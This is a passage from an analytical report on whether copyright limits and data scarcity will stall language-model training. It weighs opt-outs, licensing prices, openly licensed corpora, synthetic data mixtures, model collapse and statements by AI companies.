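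One reason the loss was so small is that other sites republish the same material. After the filtering, documents containing long passages from the New York Times were still about three-quarters as common as before. An opt-out in robots.txt covers a web address, so copies of the article elsewhere stay in the dataset. An EU-funded study reported by Pinsent Masons suggests using technology that recognises a work even when it has been renamed or reformatted. Opt-outs that applied to every copy the technology recognised would remove more text than the same number of opt-outs do now.

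Medicine was the exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without pages from medical sites that had opted out. Including those pages raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a test of health and science facts from 44.5% to 46.9%. The same pages barely helped a model previously trained on only 90 billion tokens. Opt-outs may therefore reduce performance more as training gets longer, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

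In these experiments, both models in each pair were trained on the same number of tokens, and the filtered dataset contained many more than they needed. The results suggest that the opted-out text is mostly replaceable while other text is abundant. They don't show what happens once a developer has used up the other text, which is the case that matters for the data wall.

Apertus is a larger test. Its models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, after the team applied the January 2025 opt-outs to all web text going back to 2013. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a useful comparison because it is the same size as the smaller model and was trained on about as much text. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the first 8B Apertus averaged 43.8% on factual knowledge, against 42.1% for Llama. On reasoning, mathematics and code it was well behind, at 34.0% against 45.5%.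 Version 1.5 of the 8B model, which was trained on about 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio under the same opt-out rule, reached 53.1%. The opt-outs were therefore probably not the reason the first version lagged.

Apertus 1.5 is still far behind the best open-weight models. Its 70-billion-parameter version averages 47.3% on factual knowledge, while Alibaba's 27B Qwen3.5 scores 67.7%. Nobody has trained Qwen with and without opted-out text, so the gap can't be attributed to copyright compliance. Xu and colleagues also think the original 70B model's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was too low.

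A stricter approach is to use only text whose owners have given permission or whose copyright has expired. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, old books, government documents and computer code. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat models of similar size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks, and did best in code and academic knowledge. It did worse on common-sense tests, perhaps because few personal blogs and hobby sites have open licences.

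Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train Comma on 2 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, the whole Common Pile is about 2 trillion tokens before filtering. Even if a developer kept all of it and repeated it enough to multiply its value by 3.9, the effective stock would be less than 8 trillion tokens, about half of what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. A developer limited to the Common Pile would have run out of training data years ago. More openly licensed text exists, especially in other languages, but the team left out sources whose licence information it couldn't trust.

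None of these models is close to the frontier. By the $6ND$ formula, training the 70B Apertus took about $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly 1/80 of the figure for Grok 4. The longer Comma run took about $8\times10^{22}$ FLOP. The results apply best to general knowledge, which appears on many sites, and least to specialist fields where a few publishers hold most of the good text.

### What licences add

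Some licences only restore access to text that an opt-out had removed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers admit OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others, and attribute this to licensing deals. Epoch AI's stock already includes public web pages, so such a deal adds nothing to it. The deal restores the pages to the buyer's usable stock, but not to any other developer's.

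Other licences add to the stock by opening up material that was never on the public web, such as recent books and subscription journals. In 2024 the academic publisher Wiley reported $23 million from a single licence, and Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft worth at least $10 million in its first year.

Few licensing deals have a published price, and hardly any have a token count. The largest reported news deal is OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which the Wall Street Journal, a News Corp paper, valued at more than $250 million over five years. Three other deals allow a rough estimate of how much text they cover.

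| Deal | Reported price | Estimated text | Price per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Reddit, 2024 | $60 million a year | 0.7 trillion tokens | $90 million a year |
| Amazon and the New York Times, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | 13 billion tokens | $1.5–1.9 billion a year |
| Microsoft and HarperCollins, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years | 125,000 tokens per book | $13 billion a year |

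The Reddit estimate assumes 17 billion posts and comments of 40 tokens each, and the Times estimate assumes 13 million articles of 800 words. Amazon may not have bought the full Times archive, and its price also covers showing extracts to users. Even so, the price per token varies more than a hundredfold. At the HarperCollins rate, licensing a trillion tokens of books for three years would cost $40 billion, more than the $24 billion implied by the Bartz settlement. But HarperCollins offered only a selection of older non-fiction titles, and a buyer of millions of books would expect a discount.

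Copyright owners' groups argue that licensing can supply the text developers need. Publishers hold decades of edited writing that no crawler has reached, and a contract removes the risk of a lawsuit. It can also provide cleaner files than scraping does, and new material as it is published.

But these archives are small when measured in tokens. A thousand newspaper archives the size of the Times's would hold 13 trillion tokens, or about 50 trillion effective tokens when repeated in training. Licensing all of them would delay the run-out date by about two months and, at Amazon's rate, cost $20–25 billion a year. Academic journals would delay it by only three or four days if publishers hold 100 million articles of 6,000 words each. The medical results of Fan and colleagues suggest that journals are still worth buying because training on them improves a model's knowledge of a specialist field.

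Smaller developers mostly can't afford such deals. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote training text would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages, and neither they nor the Apertus team bought any licensed archives. The expense affects competition more than the forecast date, which depends on the largest training runs, because companies that can pay for those runs can usually pay for archives too.

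Paid crawling could make licences cheaper. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites set a price per page and block crawlers that don't pay. If the owners of 8% of the 250 billion pages in Google's index charged a tenth of a cent per page, a developer could crawl all 20 billion pages for $20 million, roughly what Amazon pays the Times in a year. At that price the Times would earn about $13,000 for 13 million articles, so large publishers will probably keep negotiating their own deals and leave paid crawling to sites too small to negotiate them.

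## What could replace human text, and what AI company leaders say

Developers who run short of human text, or don't want to pay for it, can train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. Models can produce enough of it. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than Alibaba used to train Qwen3. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a training set with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. How much copyright affects synthetic data depends heavily on how developers make it.

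### How synthetic data depends on human text

Of the possible substitutes for human text, rewriting depends on it most directly. A developer gives a model an existing page and asks for a new version, such as an encyclopedia article, a list of questions and answers, or a mathematical word problem with its solution. This requires copying the page, so an opt-out or ruling that prevents developers from training on a page will usually prevent them from rewriting it too. Copyright doesn't protect the facts in the page, but a rewrite that stays close to the original wording could itself infringe.

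A model can also write freely, for example by producing a textbook chapter from a few keywords. This step copies no page, but the model's information about the subject came from its own training text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a dataset that falls between rewriting and free generation. Its developers expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles, which anyone may reuse, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. Models trained on it came within 4.7 points of a similar-sized Qwen model on multiple-choice tests with at least 80 times fewer training tokens, though they did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge. The developers generated the text with Google's Gemma and an unnamed frontier model, so copyrighted pages in those models' training data could still have contributed.

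Mathematics and programming allow a third method, because software can check the answers. The model tries a problem many times, a program compares each result with the known answer or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. People need to supply only the problems and the tests. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which was trained entirely on synthetic attempts at geometry problems. Copyright restricts this method least, since anyone may use a theorem or the rules of chess, although exam questions and the software behind many programming tasks have owners. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that the method would work for ordinary prose, where no program can reliably mark an essay.

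Developers don't always check synthetic data for correctness. Worked solutions with explicit reasoning make up nearly 17% of the K2-Horizon training set, but the team didn't check most of the mathematics or run the generated code. The team cared more about variety, because models asked to generate trillions of tokens tend to repeat a few patterns.

### Model collapse

Repetitiveness gets worse when models learn from other models' output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the problem with a fair die. If you roll it ten times without getting a 2, then re-weight it to match the results, the new die can never roll a 2. Each number has a $(5/6)^{10}$, or 16%, chance of being absent from ten rolls, so on average about one of the six disappears in the first round. Further rounds remove more numbers, and none can return.

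The chance that two rolls differ is a simple measure of the variety left. It starts at 83% and shrinks by an average of a tenth each round, reaching 10% after twenty rounds. Much more variety survives if all the earlier rolls stay in the pool and the die is re-weighted to match the whole pool, because each set of ten new rolls makes up a smaller share of the pool and changes the weights less. After twenty rounds the average chance that two rolls differ is still 71%, and it never falls below 70%.

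Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that training on generated text can damage language models. They trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. Later models assigned more probability to fewer tokens and wrote less varied text, which eventually stopped resembling the human text used to train the first model. Nicolas Papernot, a co-author, compared the process to photocopying a photocopy, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*.

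Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't discard their human text each time they train a model. The researchers largely avoided collapse when they added each model generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) summarises this result. Dohmatob and colleagues were more pessimistic, finding harm from as little as 1% synthetic data, though in a model with only 124 million parameters trained on children's stories.

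### The best share of synthetic text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) have since tested mixtures of human and synthetic text in larger experiments. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, they trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With large data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no better than web text, and freely generated textbooks by themselves were clearly worse, much as the collapse papers predicted. The web text was unfiltered, so rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning up bad pages.

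Later studies disagree about the best share. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) varied it from 10% to 90% and compared the models' test scores. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also counted the compute used for rewriting in each run's total. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compared two model sizes at the trillion-token scale.

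| Experiment | Models | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2 to 1 billion parameters | about 30% for rewritten text |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 and 6 billion parameters | 12.5% and 25% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters | 60–80% |
| Roberts and colleagues, ample human text | runs of up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | under 10%, rising to 32% with compute |
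| Roberts and colleagues, 5 billion human tokens | 3 billion parameters | 13%, rising to 71% with compute |

Much of the disagreement comes from the teams measuring different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text, and on that measure Roberts and colleagues also found a best share of about a third. For question answering, the best share in the formula Roberts and colleagues fitted rose towards 77%, close to the result of Niklaus and colleagues, whose tests included many questions. Rewriting pages as tables or worked problems may partly teach a model the format of the tests. The models of Niklaus and colleagues also did worse on common-sense tests when their training data included no ordinary web text.

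The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to a data wall. Roberts and colleagues gave each model only 5 billion tokens of human text and enough compute to train on it 3 to 24 times. Without rewrites, the models got worse after about three passes. With rewrites, the best share of synthetic text rose as compute increased relative to the amount of human text.

IFP, a think tank, objects that synthetic data is merely a compressed form of its source. That fairly describes the facts in a rewrite, but a model may learn more from a rewritten page than from training on the original again. Roberts and colleagues tested this with a rewriter trained on almost nothing beyond the same 5 billion tokens, and its rewrites still produced better results than repeating the original text.

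Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, expressed the gain as an equivalent amount of human text. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text and up to 32 rewrites of each document. Adding the rewrites worked as well as having 1.48 times as much human text. A variant that inserted explanations between parts of each document raised this to 1.80 times. The baseline model had already repeated its text as often as was useful, so the gain comes on top of repetition. If the gain held for frontier models, it would delay the run-out date by five to eight months. However, the experiment was tiny, and the rewrites came from a Llama model that had been trained on trillions of tokens, so it may have added knowledge that wasn't in the original documents.

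Rewriting could also make use of pages that developers now throw away. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, the average test score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Recovering as much text as developers now keep would double the stock and delay the date it runs out by nine and a half months. The team produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, that costs roughly $90,000 per trillion tokens, a thousandth of the annual price implied by Google's deal with Reddit.

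But rewriting doesn't reduce the effect of a copyright loss. If rewrites make every page worth 1.48 pages, losing half the pages still halves the total and brings the date forward by the same nine and a half months. Data that doesn't depend on the lost pages does reduce the effect. If a developer has 400 trillion effective tokens of human text and checked answers worth another 400 trillion, losing half the human text removes a quarter of the total and brings the date forward by about four months. Nobody has measured how much human text checked answers can replace, and they improve models far more at mathematics and code than at history.

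### AI-written pages on the web

Developers also collect synthetic text without meaning to. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 archive. They found significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited one in ten of the pages, and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

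The 35% figure is less certain for the web as a whole, because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages aren't a random sample. According to Pew Research Center, a separate study of newly published websites also found 35%. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and most of those were probably false alarms.

Epoch AI's forecast concerns human text, so AI-written pages shouldn't count towards the growth of the stock. If the web's text grows 7% a year and AI writes 35% of the additions, human text grows only about 4.6% a year. From 2024 to 2028, that would bring the run-out date forward by about six weeks. The date would not change if people wrote as much as before and the AI pages were added to that.

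The web resembles the safer version of the die experiment because new AI-generated pages are added to the older human ones. Developers can also avoid the newer pages, as Roberts and colleagues did by using only documents archived before 2023, but they lose everything people have written since.

### Images and video

Models can learn from pictures as well as text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion. They assumed that a photo holds about as much useful information as 30 tokens and counted ten years of photos. For video, they started with the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, treated each second as one photo, and scaled up the result using YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic.

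Both estimates are very rough. The inputs for video multiply to about 4,000 trillion tokens, and the published figure would result from using 10 tokens per second instead of 30. The image estimate covers all the photos people take, including the many they never post.

Villalobos and colleagues judged these stocks too small to prevent a bottleneck because they are of the same order of magnitude as the text on the web, while demand more than doubles every year. Adding the published figures to the 510 trillion raw tokens of web text roughly quadruples the total and delays the date when data runs out by 20 months. If video is counted as 4,000 trillion tokens, the delay is about two and a half years. These delays are upper limits because they assume that training a language model on pictures is as useful as training it on the equivalent amount of text.

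If developers could use the images and video freely, a delay of 20 months would offset the loss of three-quarters of the text. But photographers and film studios have copyright claims too, as Getty's suit against Stability AI and the Hamburg photographer's case show. A ruling that training needs a licence would probably also cover pictures, so developers would lose much of the substitute along with the text.

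### What leaders have said about a shortage

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in a 2023 interview with the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton that there was a 10% chance that AI scaling would stall for lack of data. A data shortage has not stalled it so far. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text, but that reinforcement learning (training on attempts that earn a reward, such as checked answers) kept up the overall pace.

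Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a United Nations event in May 2024 that OpenAI had generated a lot of synthetic data, but that it would be strange if the best way to train a model was to generate "like, a quadrillion tokens" and feed them back in. The experiments with mixtures support his doubts about relying on synthetic text alone. Nobody has published a test at the scale he described, which is a hundred times the synthetic data in K2-Horizon.

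In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would unquestionably end. He argued that there was only one internet and that its data wasn't growing, as Bell recounts in *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*. He called this "peak data". In a livestreamed conversation on X in January 2025, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, claimed that AI companies had already exhausted human data for training. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both claims.

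Taken literally, Musk's claim was wrong. Three months later Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, while Epoch AI's central estimates imply that about 100 trillion tokens of good web text exist, without counting repeats. Musk may have meant the best or most easily obtained text, which would be harder to disprove. Sutskever's prediction has been more accurate so far, because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the progress. But pretraining continues, and the K2-Horizon team found that web text becomes more useful as models grow, while the benefit of mathematical data levels off.

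By 2026 the warnings covered more than web text. In July Will Depue, who has worked at OpenAI, wrote in *A Stargate for Data* that developers would soon exhaust public text and were also running short of hard tasks for reinforcement learning. His figure of 300 trillion useful tokens matches Epoch AI's, so it probably isn't independent evidence. He predicted that AI companies' spending on data would grow from about $7 billion a year to more than $100 billion by 2030. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI at about the same time, blamed models' uneven performance on missing training data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*.

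Depue and Ho are mainly concerned with skills that people rarely write down, such as how an accountant works through a difficult case. AI companies wouldn't gain that knowledge from more web pages or lose it through copyright suits over them. Epoch AI's forecast is about the quantity of text, so its accuracy wouldn't show whether Depue and Ho are right. Depue's spending forecast does bear on licences. At the rate Amazon pays the New York Times, licensing a thousand newspaper archives would take up about a quarter of a $100 billion budget.

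### What companies tell courts and governments

AI companies have been firmer about needing copyrighted text when arguing over copyright law. OpenAI told a House of Lords committee, in evidence published in January 2024, that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. In March 2025 it told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies lost fair use. Anthropic, defending a suit by music publishers, told a federal court in 2024 that it could not license enough text for a model like Claude at any price.

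These claims are compatible with warnings about a data wall, because a company that has already used most of the available text has more to lose if a court takes some of it away. Meta's argument in Kadrey that a single book makes almost no difference to a model is also compatible with those warnings, since removing one book from millions can have no measurable effect on a model even if removing all of them would seriously damage it.

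They fit less well with the idea that synthetic data can replace human text. If it could, losing copyrighted pages would matter little once a company had a model good enough to write replacements. The experiments suggest it can do so only partly, because the best results on ordinary text still come from mixtures that are mostly human-written.

OpenAI's claim that training is "impossible" without copyrighted material is too strong for small models, as Kandpal and colleagues showed by training Comma on the Common Pile, a collection of public domain and openly licensed text. The claim is still plausible for the leading models OpenAI was writing about, because the Common Pile is far too small to train them.
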